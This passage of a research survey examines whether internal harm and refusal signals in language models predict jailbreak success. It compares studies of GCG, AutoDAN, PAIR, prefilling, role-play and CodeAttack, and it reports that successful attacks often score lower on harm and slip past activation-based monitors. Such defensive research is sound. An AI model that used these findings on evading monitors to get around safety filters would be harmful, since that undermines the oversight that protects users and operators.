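The researchers also measured all 1,024 attention heads separately. Heads in the first 11 layers were at chance for both harm and outcome. In the middle layers, the average head had an AUROC of 0.708 for harm and 0.267 for outcome, and the late layers were similar. Across the heads, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.85. Most of this correlation could arise without different heads handling harm and compliance, because it still averaged −0.71 when the researchers simulated outcomes that depended only on whether the overall score was low.

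### Support from refused and answered requests

Two other studies found the same pattern with different methods. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts that included 410 harmful ones. It used Latent Guard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. At the last token of the instruction, refused harmful prompts tended to score higher than answered ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. Luo and colleagues treat answered prompts as the positive cases, which would make this AUROC 0.29.

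Some of that effect comes from the text of the requests, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.62. Mishra and colleagues then compared only prompts that the same number of other models had refused, which roughly controls for how likely models in general are to refuse a request. Latent Guard's figure fell to 0.59 and was clearly above chance in only six models. At the last token of the template, the figure fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and stayed above chance in 14 models. A harm score from the end of the prompt therefore follows the particular model's decision much more closely than one from the end of the instruction.

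These figures measure refusal, not harmful compliance. The researchers labeled a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase. When they checked 135 of the harmful prompts counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used judged responses instead, testing four monitors that read only the text and three that read activations. The test set was 647 harmful requests worded at three levels of explicitness. With the least explicit wording and a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that Gemma 4 31B refused as one it answered. For example, a linear probe on activations caught 67% of the refused requests and 21% of the answered ones.

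Karne attributes the gap to explicit wording, which both the model and the monitors treat as a sign of harm. A less explicit request gets a lower harm score and is more likely to be answered, so the ranking can reverse even if the monitor has no information about the model's decision. To test this, he took the average difference in activations between explicit and indirect wordings and added it to the activations of one text monitor. The monitor's detection rate on answered requests rose from 26% to 100% without any change to the text, while a random change of equal size had almost no effect. The experiment covered one monitor and no jailbreak wrappers, so it shows that explicitness could produce a reversal but not that it produced the one on Llama.

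### Other models

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a harm score from each of the three models and tested every score against every model's responses to the same 100 wrapped harmful prompts.

| Source of the harm score | Llama's outcomes | Mistral's outcomes | Qwen's outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.163 |
| Mistral | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.190 |
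| Qwen | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.078 |

All six figures for Llama's and Qwen's outcomes have intervals below 0.5, while none of the three for Mistral's does. Qwen's result is based on only 10 successes, so its exact size is uncertain.

Mistral was a poor test of what makes wrapping succeed because the wrappers hardly changed how often it gave harmful responses. It gave them to 68 of the plain requests and 70 of the wrapped ones. Wrapping turned 14 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Mistral results neither confirm nor contradict the idea that wrappers lower harm scores where they succeed. They do show that the harm score would not have been useful to an operator trying to predict Mistral's responses.

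### Stronger attacks

The five wrappers are simple fixed texts. Luo and colleagues also tested seven published attack methods on Llama, this time with harmful requests from JailbreakBench and HarmBench. The success rates in the table are based on Llama Guard's judgments.

| Attack | Requests | Success, plain to attacked | Outcome AUROC, Llama Guard | Outcome AUROC, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 200 | 10% to 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
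| Many-shot | 200 | 10% to 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GCG | 100 | 11% to 17% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 5% to 34% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| PAIR | 100 | 5% to 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| TAP | 50 | 2% to 16% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 50 | 2% to 38% | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The reversal is strongest for GCG and AutoDAN, where the score performs clearly below chance under both judges. For Many-shot and PAIR, the score has little or no relation to the outcome. Six of the 14 figures have intervals entirely below 0.5, and none has an interval entirely above it. The pooled estimate is 0.313, with an interval from 0.212 to 0.422.

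Some requests may both have low harm scores and be easy to get answered in any form. To account for this, the researchers fitted a model that included the attack method and the plain request's harm score. A one-standard-deviation increase in the attacked prompt's score was still associated with about 42% lower odds of success using Llama Guard's labels and 30% lower odds using Qwen3's. At the earlier filter's threshold, 325 of the 354 attacks that Llama Guard labeled successful passed the filter.

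Llama Guard also guided several of these attacks' searches for a working prompt, which could bias its labels in their favour. This makes Qwen3's agreement on GCG and AutoDAN more valuable. The team found and corrected an error that had matched some scores and responses with the wrong requests in five of the attack sets. The table shows the corrected figures, which led to the same conclusions.

### Training on outcomes instead

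Despite the reversal, the attention measurements do contain positive information about success. Luo and colleagues showed this by training a new classifier on the same kind of measurements, with Llama's outcomes as labels instead of harm. They kept each request entirely in either the training or the test data, so the classifier could not do well by memorizing which requests had worked.

| Test | Outcome-trained classifier | Best simple comparison |
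|---|---|---|
| Wrapped harmful prompts | 0.930 | about 0.77, each wrapper's success rate |
| One wrapper left out of training | 0.875 | |
| WildJailbreak | 0.725 | 0.651, word frequencies |

The classifier's lead over the wrapper success rates suggests that it detected differences between requests as well as between wrappers. This finding is less secure than the overall result because when the classifier was trained on Qwen3's 14 successes instead of Llama Guard's 27, it reached an AUROC of 0.883, but the researchers could no longer show that it outperformed the success rates alone. When they shuffled the outcome labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, as expected.

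In the filter example, blocking 35 of the 100 attacks by harm score left 65, of which 35.4% succeeded. Blocking the same number by a score trained on outcomes lowered the success rate to 6.2% (4 of 65).

WildJailbreak is a harder and more realistic test because its prompts don't follow five fixed templates. The researchers used 350 of its prompts, of which 133 succeeded. The harm score had an outcome AUROC of 0.359, so prompts with higher scores again tended to succeed less often. The outcome-trained classifier reached 0.725. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.651, so a developer could get much of the benefit from the text alone. In a paired comparison, the internal measurements added 0.077, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.139.

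### Why the classifier transferred to a new wrapper

An AUROC of 0.875 on a wrapper left out of training does not necessarily contradict the finding by Kirch and colleagues that outcome-trained probes were often below 50% accuracy on new attack methods, because the tests differ in several ways. The most important difference is probably how new the held-out attacks were.

All five wrappers in Luo and colleagues' study are short English texts that give the model a role, permission or a reason to answer. When a classifier is trained on four of them, the fifth is similar to its training data. Kirch and colleagues used 35 methods that change the prompt in very different ways, including encodings and long runs of invented dialogue.

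The measures also differ, since Kirch and colleagues reported accuracy, which a badly placed threshold can lower, and Luo and colleagues reported AUROC. In most of the success-failure pairs in Luo and colleagues' test, the success and the failure used different wrappers, and two wrappers account for 21 of the 27 successes. If those two resemble each other, a classifier trained on one could recognise the other as likely to succeed. The AUROC of 0.875 is good evidence of transfer between related wrappers, but it doesn't show that the classifier would work on a new kind of jailbreak.

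### The harm score on reworded and encoded prompts

Luo and colleagues also tested how well the score recognises harmful requests, the task it was trained for, when the prompts change. They used all the attention heads for these tests. The harm AUROC was 0.985 on BeaverTails, 0.858 on paraphrased prompts and 0.850 on WildJailbreak. Translating prompts into Chinese reduced it to 0.802, and translating them into French reduced it to 0.778.

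The type of classifier made little difference on BeaverTails, where linear classifiers and decision trees both scored about 0.98. It mattered more on the changed prompts, where the linear classifiers averaged 0.55 and 0.64 and the trees averaged 0.75.

Encoded prompts are another case where harmless requests need the same treatment as harmful ones. When the researchers encoded only the harmful prompts, the harm score separated them from plain harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of how varied the characters are, which uses no language model, reached at least 0.997 on the same comparison. When the researchers encoded both kinds of prompt, the harm score fell to chance, between 0.50 and 0.52, because it had been detecting the encoding.

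Thresholds were less reliable than rankings. The researchers used harmless BeaverTails prompts to set a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1%. On WildJailbreak, the actual rate was 0.2%, and the filter caught only 3% of harmful prompts, while a better threshold would have caught 25%. The thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated instructions instead produced too many false alarms. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

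### Few successes and shared requests

The main results are based on 27 successes for Llama and 10 for Qwen. The nine comparisons across models and the 14 with stronger attacks all draw on the same pool of 200 harmful requests. Luo and colleagues estimate that these 23 comparisons provide about as much information as two or three independent tests, so they did not treat each result as independent evidence.

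Automated judges supplied all the outcome labels, and no person checked a blinded sample. The researchers excluded a third judge from their conclusions because it marked about 30% of plain refusals as successful attacks. They ran most of the stronger attacks only on Llama. They repeated Best-of-N and Many-shot on Mistral and Qwen, but they did not test whether GCG and AutoDAN would produce such a strong reversal on another model.

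## When a model complies although its activations register harm

In Luo and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, harm scores tended to be lower for successful attacks than for failed ones. Researchers have given two accounts of how attacks succeed. In the hidden-harm account, the jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless in the model's activations, so the model doesn't refuse. In the suppressed-refusal account, the activations still mark the request as harmful, but the jailbreak blocks the usual refusal.

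If jailbreaks work by hiding a request's harmfulness from the model, a low harm score on a request known to be harmful is a sign that the model will comply. If they work by suppressing refusal instead, successful and failed attacks may have equally high harm scores, and only a refusal score could separate them.

### Successful attacks closer to harmless prompts

Lin, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of the hidden-harm account in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*. They recorded the last layer's activation at the last input token for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar length and format. They then reduced these activations to the two dimensions of greatest variation and drew a line from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless one.

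The table shows the average distance of attack prompts from the harmless centre along this line. In each pair, the first number is for failed attacks and the second is for successful ones.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0 | 72.6, 45.5 | 74.9, 46.1 | 37.5, 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 49.3, 27.9 | 38.9, 29.2 | 26.7, 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 41.7, 39.4 | 44.7, 35.1 | 29.3, 27.2 |
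| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 40.7, 38.3 | 61.0, 43.5 | 33.9, 35.9 |

Successful attacks were closer to the harmless centre in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was PAIR on Gemma, whose activations barely separated harmful from harmless prompts in the first place.

The distances would be much less useful for comparing attack methods. In all four models, the average failed PAIR prompt was closer to the harmless centre than the average successful GCG or AutoDAN prompt. On Llama 2 7B, a cut-off at 40 would misclassify both the average failed PAIR prompt and the average successful GCG prompt. PAIR rewrites the request in ordinary prose, while GCG adds a strange string to the original request, so the distance may partly reflect the kind of text in the prompt. These averages also don't show how much the successful and failed prompts overlap.

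### A survey of 26 jailbreak types

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested a much wider range of attacks, with 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful questions and seven models. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one that kept most of the words and the sentence structure. They averaged the activations at the last instruction token in a middle layer for each set of questions, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Because the two versions of each question are similar, this direction should depend less on phrasing than one built from two unrelated datasets.

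For plain harmful questions on Vicuna 13B, the similarity between the activations and this direction rose steeply towards the end of the instruction. The similarity there was lower for successful jailbreaks of every type. Most of the other models showed a similar drop, but it was much smaller on MPT 7B.

The size of the drop in similarity did not match how often each jailbreak succeeded. The two types with the largest drops both mix the harmful question with unrelated, harmless writing tasks, but on Vicuna 13B one succeeded 79% of the time and the other 33%. On Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play attack with a comparatively small drop succeeded about 96% of the time. In the mixed prompts, the text nearest the measured token may be a harmless task, so a low similarity may reflect that task rather than the harmful question.

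The comparison also covers only successful jailbreaks. It shows that they score lower than plain requests, but predicting success requires knowing whether they also score lower than failed attempts of the same type, which the comparison doesn't show.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether the change in the activations' harmfulness component contributes to an attack's success. For each jailbreak type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations when the jailbreak is added to a request. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran usually stopped attacks of other types too. They then removed the harmfulness component from the vectors and repeated the test. The table shows the share of previously successful attacks that still worked on each of five of the models.

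| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harm component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |

Removing the harm component eliminated most of the vectors' advantage over a random vector on Vicuna 13B, about half of it on Qwen, and very little on MPT. The harmfulness direction therefore matters a great deal in some models, but jailbreaks also change something else that affects refusal.

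The paper's explanation for this allows for suppressed refusal. A model might detect harm in an unusual prompt without this leading to a refusal, or its training to follow instructions might override the refusal. An earlier version, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), looked for the second effect with a "helpfulness" direction, but found that it was inversely related to harmfulness and refusal. That result gives little evidence of a separate push towards helpfulness, because the same signal could reflect a drop in harmfulness or refusal.

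### Harm or refusal at the end of the prompt

The direction that Ball and colleagues call harmfulness may partly represent refusal. They checked it by adding it to harmless questions, which made the models refuse, but a refusal direction would have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues also place these measurements at the end of the template, which they link mainly to refusal. They argue that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless prompts there only because the model is about to answer both. The same objection would apply to the distances Lin and colleagues measured if their last input token came from the template.

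Ball and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and built a second harmfulness direction from activations averaged over all the instruction's tokens. They again found lower harmfulness for successful jailbreaks, although the drop was smaller in every model except MPT. This weakens the objection, but the averaged direction could still partly represent refusal.

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar difficulty. It studied seven jailbreak methods on five models, using probes trained to separate harmful from safe prompts, and found that jailbreaks moved harmful prompts towards the safe side. But the probes may have learned whether the model was about to refuse, rather than whether the prompt was harmful. When He, Xu and colleagues looked at which words each probe direction makes more likely, they found one set for agreeing and another for refusing.

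### Answered requests with positive harm scores

The main evidence for suppressed refusal comes from Zhao and colleagues. For each prompt, they averaged the similarity scores from their sorting experiment over all layers to get a harm score at the end of the instruction and a refusal score at the end of the template. A positive harm score means the prompt is closer to the harmful group.

Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered had positive harm scores, consistent with the averages from the sorting experiment.

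However, the researchers counted a response as an answer if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so an evasive or useless reply would count. Mishra and colleagues checked responses that a similar rule had counted as answers, and most gave no harmful help. The model may therefore not have complied with some of the prompts that had high harm scores.

Jailbreaks that used persuasion sometimes made the harm score negative. Optimised suffixes and prompt templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harm score could stay high. Zhao and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies every prompt with a positive harm score as harmful. They compared it with Llama Guard 3.

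The table shows the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first. All the jailbreak prompts had succeeded against the model in question.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attacks | 100, 100 | 91.0, 99.2 | 100, 97.8 |
| Persuasion attacks | 41.6, 0 | 65.0, 6.8 | 75.0, 17.8 |
| Template attacks | 100, 76.0 | 100, 50.0 | 53.5, 91.4 |
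| Plain harmful requests, answered | 93.9, 45.5 | 59.3, 37.3 | 54.6, 59.4 |
| Plain harmless requests, refused | 100, 84.4 | 78.5, 50.0 | 91.6, 50.0 |

These results support suppressed refusal as an explanation for suffix attacks on all three models and for template attacks on the two Llama models. The support is much weaker elsewhere. On Qwen2, nearly half of the successful template attacks and nearly half of the answered plain requests had harm scores on the harmless side, as did 58.4% of the persuasion attacks on Llama 2.

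The accuracy figures leave out failed attacks, so they don't show whether the harm score would rank successful attacks below failed ones.

Zhao and colleagues separated harm scores from compliance more cleanly by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions, then testing them on new ones. The models began to comply, but the harm scores of the new instructions hardly changed. The instructions were plain and identical before and after training, so a change in wording can't explain the result. A forecast based on the harm score would have missed the change in behaviour.

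After fine-tuning, the researchers also compared activations at the last template token for harmless instructions and for harmful ones that the model now answered. The difference between the two groups still worked as a refusal direction, and adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions. Because the model answered both groups, their activations should have been much the same if the token reflected only the decision to refuse or answer. Some trace of harm, or of a refusal that no longer happened, must have remained there. A refusal score read at that token is therefore a less direct measure of the outcome than the sorting experiment suggested.

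### A lower score that is still positive

The two accounts disagree partly because they compare the same kind of score with different reference points. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average harm score is −0.3 for harmless requests, 0.5 for plain harmful requests and 0.2 for successful jailbreaks. A researcher who compares successful jailbreaks with plain harmful requests would report that the harm score fell by 0.3. Another who checks whether the score is above zero would report that the model still registers harm. Both descriptions are correct, but we can't infer from either what failed jailbreaks would score.

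The studies also differ in where they measured harm, how they defined it and which attacks they used.

| Study | Prompts that define harm | Token | Layer | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Harmful and harmless prompts of similar format | Last input token | Last | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR |
| Ball and colleagues | Harmful questions and harmless rewrites | Last instruction token, possibly from the template | Middle | 26 types, mostly fixed wrappers |
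| Zhao and colleagues | Mainly refused harmful and answered harmless requests | Last token of the user's instruction | Average of all | GCG, persuasion, templates |
| *HARC* | Harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary ones from UltraChat | Last token of the user's instruction | 27 of 32 on Llama | Role-play, PAIR, CodeAttack |

The same nominal token position can fall on different text in different attacks. In a suffix attack it falls on the suffix, but in a template that ends with the request it falls on the request itself, where a high harm score is less surprising. A persuasion attack rewords the whole request, so it may contain none of the original tokens.

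### Three patterns among successful attacks

The measurements in *HARC* suggest that neither account covers every attack. The paper reports harm and refusal scores for three kinds of successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, including DAN, a role-play attack, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task.

Role-play lowered the refusal score but left the harm score high, the same pattern as in suppressed refusal. PAIR prompts had a lower harm score than ordinary harmless prompts, but their refusal signal was active. CodeAttack prompts scored low on both and lay close to harmless prompts.

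The table shows what a forecaster would predict if they treated a high score of either kind as a sign of refusal. All three attacks succeeded, so the correct forecast is compliance.

| Attack | Harm score | Refusal score | Forecast from harm | Forecast from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | High | Low | Refusal (wrong) | Compliance (right) |
| PAIR | Low | High | Compliance (right) | Refusal (wrong) |
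| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Compliance (right) | Compliance (right) |

A filter for harmful requests would work best on role-play, the attack for which the harm score gives the wrong prediction, and would miss the other two attacks. For CodeAttack, both scores correctly suggest that the model will answer, but they suggest the same for a harmless request, so they don't indicate that the answer will be harmful.

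Using both scores could help predict whether a model will comply with a request already known to be harmful. A rule that predicts compliance whenever either score is low would be right about all three groups in the table, but it could be wrong about many failed attacks, which *HARC* does not plot. If failed role-play attacks have the same high harm scores and low refusal scores as successful ones, the two scores identify the attack method rather than whether the attack succeeds.

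PAIR's active refusal signal seems to conflict with Coalson and Hong's finding that jailbreaks, including PAIR, weaken the refusal direction. Both results could hold if PAIR prompts have lower refusal scores than plain harmful requests but higher scores than harmless ones. A model can then comply with a PAIR prompt whose refusal score is well above that of a typical harmless prompt, and a threshold halfway between the scores of plain harmful and plain harmless prompts could misclassify that PAIR prompt.

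The PAIR pattern is less certain on Qwen2.5 7B because *HARC* describes it in two ways. In one passage, it places PAIR at moderate to high values on both scores, but in another it reports a negative harm score on both Qwen and Llama. CodeAttack overlapped with harmless prompts on both models.

### Harm signals during the answer

*HARC* also measured harm and refusal signals as the models wrote their answers, using directions built from the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refused responses. Harm signals returned for all three attacks. Answers to role-play and PAIR prompts scored high on both harm and refusal, much like harmful answers to plain requests. CodeAttack answers had weaker signals but no longer overlapped with harmless ones.

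These signals come too late to forecast compliance before generation. They are also easier to explain than a harm signal in the prompt, because the text now contains the harmful content, even if the request disguised it. The paper plots each attack at the token where its signal peaks, which makes the harm signal's return look as strong as possible.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models so that harm and refusal signals would rise together on harmful inputs. If the three patterns describe real differences between attacks, this training should help most against attacks where at least one signal is already present. The table shows the judge's average harmfulness rating, from 0 to 1, for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column is for a control model that had the same training to refuse and to preserve normal behaviour, but was not trained to link the two signals.

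| Attack | Original model | Control | Linked signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Persuasion | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| CodeAttack | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

PAIR and persuasion attacks became almost harmless, while CodeAttack changed little. Linking the signals only during the answer reduced CodeAttack's rating further, to 0.22, which fits the finding that its harm signal appears mainly in the answer. The experiment is better evidence than the plots alone because it shows that the signals can affect refusal once training connects them. It doesn't show that the signals predict which individual attacks would have worked on the original model.

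### What "the model knows" would have to mean

*HARC* says that a model producing harmful text "knows what it is producing", and Zhao and colleagues refer to the model's "belief" that a request is harmful. But they measured a resemblance between activations, and a prompt can resemble harmful examples because of its topic or wording.

Dataset wording is a particular concern for *HARC* because its harmfulness direction contrasts one collection of harmful requests with an unrelated collection of ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues showed that classifiers built from such contrasts can depend heavily on phrasing. The PAIR result also suggests an effect of wording, since PAIR's harm score on Llama was negative in nearly every layer, most strongly in the first few, before the model has done much processing. *HARC* suggests that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text. A direction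 that responds to this style could produce the low score even if later layers represent the harm in some other way.

Latent Guard's results on other datasets also suggest that its score measures something narrower than harm in general. On ToxicChat, the collection of real users' prompts, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught only about a third of the unsafe prompts. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but also flagged 64.7% of the safe ones. This version was also the one that caught every successful suffix and template attack. If it flags most unfamiliar text, some of those detections may not depend on recognising the request inside the jailbreak. Running the guard on harmless requests with the same suffixes and templates would have tested this.

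On a second dataset, OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version detected only 21.5% of the sexual content labelled unsafe. Adding a small number of examples from the same category to its harmful references raised this to 94.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the original references covered too few kinds of harm. Both figures are for unsafe text only, so they don't show whether the extra examples also increased false alarms.

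Other results are harder to explain by vocabulary. The refused harmless requests in the guard's test came from XSTest, whose prompts use alarming words, yet the guard classified 78.5% to 100% of them as harmless. A score that only counted dangerous words would have failed this test. However, the guard's pool of harmless references included other XSTest prompts, so it may have had examples of this style labeled "harmless".

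The strongest evidence that the model judges harm is causal. In the reply-inversion test, adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 say that harmless requests could cause harm. A direction that only tracked a dataset's wording would not obviously have this effect. But the effect depended on the topic. Zhao and colleagues subtracted harmfulness directions derived from different categories of harm on requests about hate, harassment and violence. The direction from the same category changed the model's answer to "No" for all the requests, as did the one from adult content. The direction from political campaigning did so for 32%, and an average over all categories for 52%. Qwen2 therefore seems to use several related signals for different kinds of harm, and a single harm score can miss some of them.

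The test also used plain requests and asked the model directly about harm, so it shows only that the direction can influence a judgement when the prompt calls for one. During a jailbreak, the direction might be active even though the model makes no such judgement, or later layers might not use it. Reblitz-Richardson also failed to beat a random direction on Llama 3.1 8B, which is another reason not to assume that the result holds for every model.

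Better evidence that a model recognises the harm in a successful jailbreak would come from tests like these:

- Put harmful requests and harmless rewrites on the same topic into the same jailbreak. The harm score should be higher for the harmful versions, including in attacks that succeed.
- Build the direction without any examples from one category of harm, then test it on that category.
- After a successful jailbreak prompt, ask the model whether the request could cause harm. It should say yes, and subtracting the harmfulness direction from the request's tokens should change that answer more often than subtracting a random direction of the same size.

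Ball and colleagues' rewrites and Luo and colleagues' wrapped harmless requests already provide most of the material for the first test. A positive result would rule out the wrapper and much of the wording as explanations, but the model might still not use the signal.

The last test addresses that problem, but the added question could itself lead the model to assess the harm, even if it had not done so when it complied. A researcher could partly check this by recording the harm score before the question appears, since later text cannot change the activations of earlier tokens. If the prompts with higher scores were also the ones the model later called harmful, the score would at least reflect information that the model can use to judge the request.

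## What happens after the prompt: opened answers, reasoning, random sampling and judges

A forecast made at the end of the prompt can use only what the prompt contains, but the outcome also depends on what happens afterward. A user may supply the first words of the answer, or the model may reason at length before it answers. Random sampling and the choice of judge can also change the outcome.

### Answers with a supplied opening

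Some chat services let a user write the first words of the model's reply. In a prefilling attack, the user writes an opening that agrees to a harmful request, and the model continues from there. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested the attack on four small models, using harmful requests from AdvBench. Kwon also trained a harm probe on the last prompt token to separate such requests from ordinary Alpaca instructions.

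| Model | Refusals without the attack | Refusals under attack | Harm AUROC | Mean harm score of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.996 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.990 | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.998 | 0.907 |

The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, yet the models answered nearly all the harmful requests. Most of these answers contained harmful help. Kwon checked 48 of them from the smaller Qwen model and found that 45 were harmful.

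The attack supplies the opening words of the answer, which come after the prompt, so it cannot change the prompt's activations or the harm scores. On the smaller Qwen model, Kwon reports an average harm score of 0.975 for answered requests and 0.966 for refused ones. But the attack left so few refusals that the refused group consists of the harmful requests without a supplied opening. Both averages therefore come from nearly the same prompts, and we would expect them to be close.

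Kwon also treated the model's own behaviour as a harm detector, counting a refusal as "harmful". Under attack, this detector had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52 in the three models where Kwon could calculate it, so refusal no longer separated harmful requests from harmless ones. These figures do not measure how well the probe forecasts compliance.

Any forecast from the prompt alone would do badly on a test that includes the same harmful requests with and without a supplied opening. Suppose the test has 100 requests in both versions, and the smaller Qwen model behaves as in the table. All 100 plain versions fail and 97 of the prefilled versions succeed, which gives 97 successes and 103 failures. Even a score that perfectly identified the 97 vulnerable requests would be the same for both versions of each request, so its AUROC would be only 0.53. A rule that ignored the prompt and checked whether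 the answer had a supplied opening would reach 0.99.

An operator who wants to block harmful requests is in a better position, since the attack leaves the harm score intact. Kwon's probe flagged all the attacked requests with no false alarms on Alpaca instructions. But the attacked requests came from AdvBench, like the probe's training data. The probe's average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests and 0.49 on XSTest's harmful prompts, which are worded differently. These averages suggest that a threshold of 0.5 would miss many harmful prompts, though they don't measure accuracy directly. When Kwon added a second source of harmful examples to the training data, the probe caught more harmful prompts, but its false-alarm rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 12% to 64%.

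### A weaker opening

Kwon also used a less committal opening on the smaller Qwen model to study which requests succeed. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm probe could now predict refusal to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.63 at one layer and 0.72 at the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal at close to chance.

Requests with higher harm scores were more likely to be refused, which agrees with the reversal Luo and colleagues found. Kwon's figures would be 0.37 and 0.28 with compliance as the positive case, as in their study. But the sample is small, and Kwon did not control for the topic or severity of the requests.

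Kwon then looked for a direction that separates refusal from compliance among the same 70 requests. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gave an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.640 for the harm direction. Searching all layers and the first four answer tokens raised the best AUROC for a single direction to 0.727. A logistic-regression probe reached about 0.85.

Kwon concludes from this gap that the model's decision is spread over many directions. But a logistic-regression probe also relies on a single direction, and it may do better only because, unlike a difference in means, it accounts for variation within each group. 0.727 is the best of many results on a small sample, so it is probably too high, and the same may be true of 0.85.

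### Signals in the first words of the answer

If the prompt does not determine whether the model refuses, the start of the answer may. Kwon added the harm direction to different parts of answers given under attack and counted how often the model returned to refusing. Adding it to the first half restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength.

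The supplied opening seems to work mainly through a language model's general tendency to continue a text consistently. Kwon blocked attention from early answer tokens to that opening. In the smaller Qwen model, this raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens had no such effect. In the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, the same change cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%.

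A harm score read from activations in the answer depends heavily on the words at the point of measurement. At the start of the answer, the average projection onto the harm direction was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it. When Kwon supplied a harmless opening about a fun fact after the same harmful requests, the projection fell further, to −0.82, so a low projection doesn't necessarily indicate an attack.

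Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured how soon the outcome shows in a model's logits, without using activations. At each step they subtracted the average logit of words associated with refusal from that of words associated with compliance:

margin = mean logit of compliance words − mean logit of refusal words

A negative margin means refusal words are ahead. They computed it once at the end of the prompt and again before each word of the answer, using 60 harmful requests for each combination of four models and three attacks.

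The average margin over the first five generated tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.771. The time at which the margin first turned negative did slightly better, at 0.784, and a classifier trained on 13 features of the margin's trajectory reached 0.826. Success rates varied from 5% to 80% across the 12 combinations of model and attack, so part of this accuracy may come from differences between combinations rather than between prompts.

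The margins also show why a forecast at the end of the prompt can be wrong. In 40.0% of failed attacks, the margin favoured compliance before the first word but refusal on average during the answer, so forecasting compliance from a positive margin at the end of the prompt would have been wrong. The same reversal occurred in only 7.7% of successful attacks. Zero is a rough cut-off, though, because Park and colleagues found that the same margin can mean different things on different models.

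They also built a rule that stops an answer early, based on when the margin first favours refusal. It reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plain harmless questions. On Mistral, it cut the success rate of a fictional-scenario attack from 80% to zero, but it had no effect in any of the four models on an attack that builds up context over several turns. An operator who waits for five tokens has more information but can no longer act before the model starts writing.

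### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before the final answer, so the answer is much further from the end of the prompt. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether activations during the reasoning could predict whether the final answer would be harmful.

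They used five open-weight reasoning models and harmful requests from StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. For each request, they let the model reason, then cut its reasoning short after each sentence in turn and had it answer from there. This gave a label for every stage of the reasoning. They trained logistic-regression probes on the last layer's activation at the end of each sentence, reduced to 50 numbers, and tested them on new requests.

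Since up to 75% of the answers were unsafe, the researchers treated safe answers as the positive class. The table gives two measures for each method. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the safe answers and is usually right when it predicts one. The area under the precision-recall curve measures the same trade-off over all thresholds. The text column shows the best result on each measure from several classifiers and a small GPT-4.1 model that read the written reasoning.

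| Model and requests | Random baseline | Best text method | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
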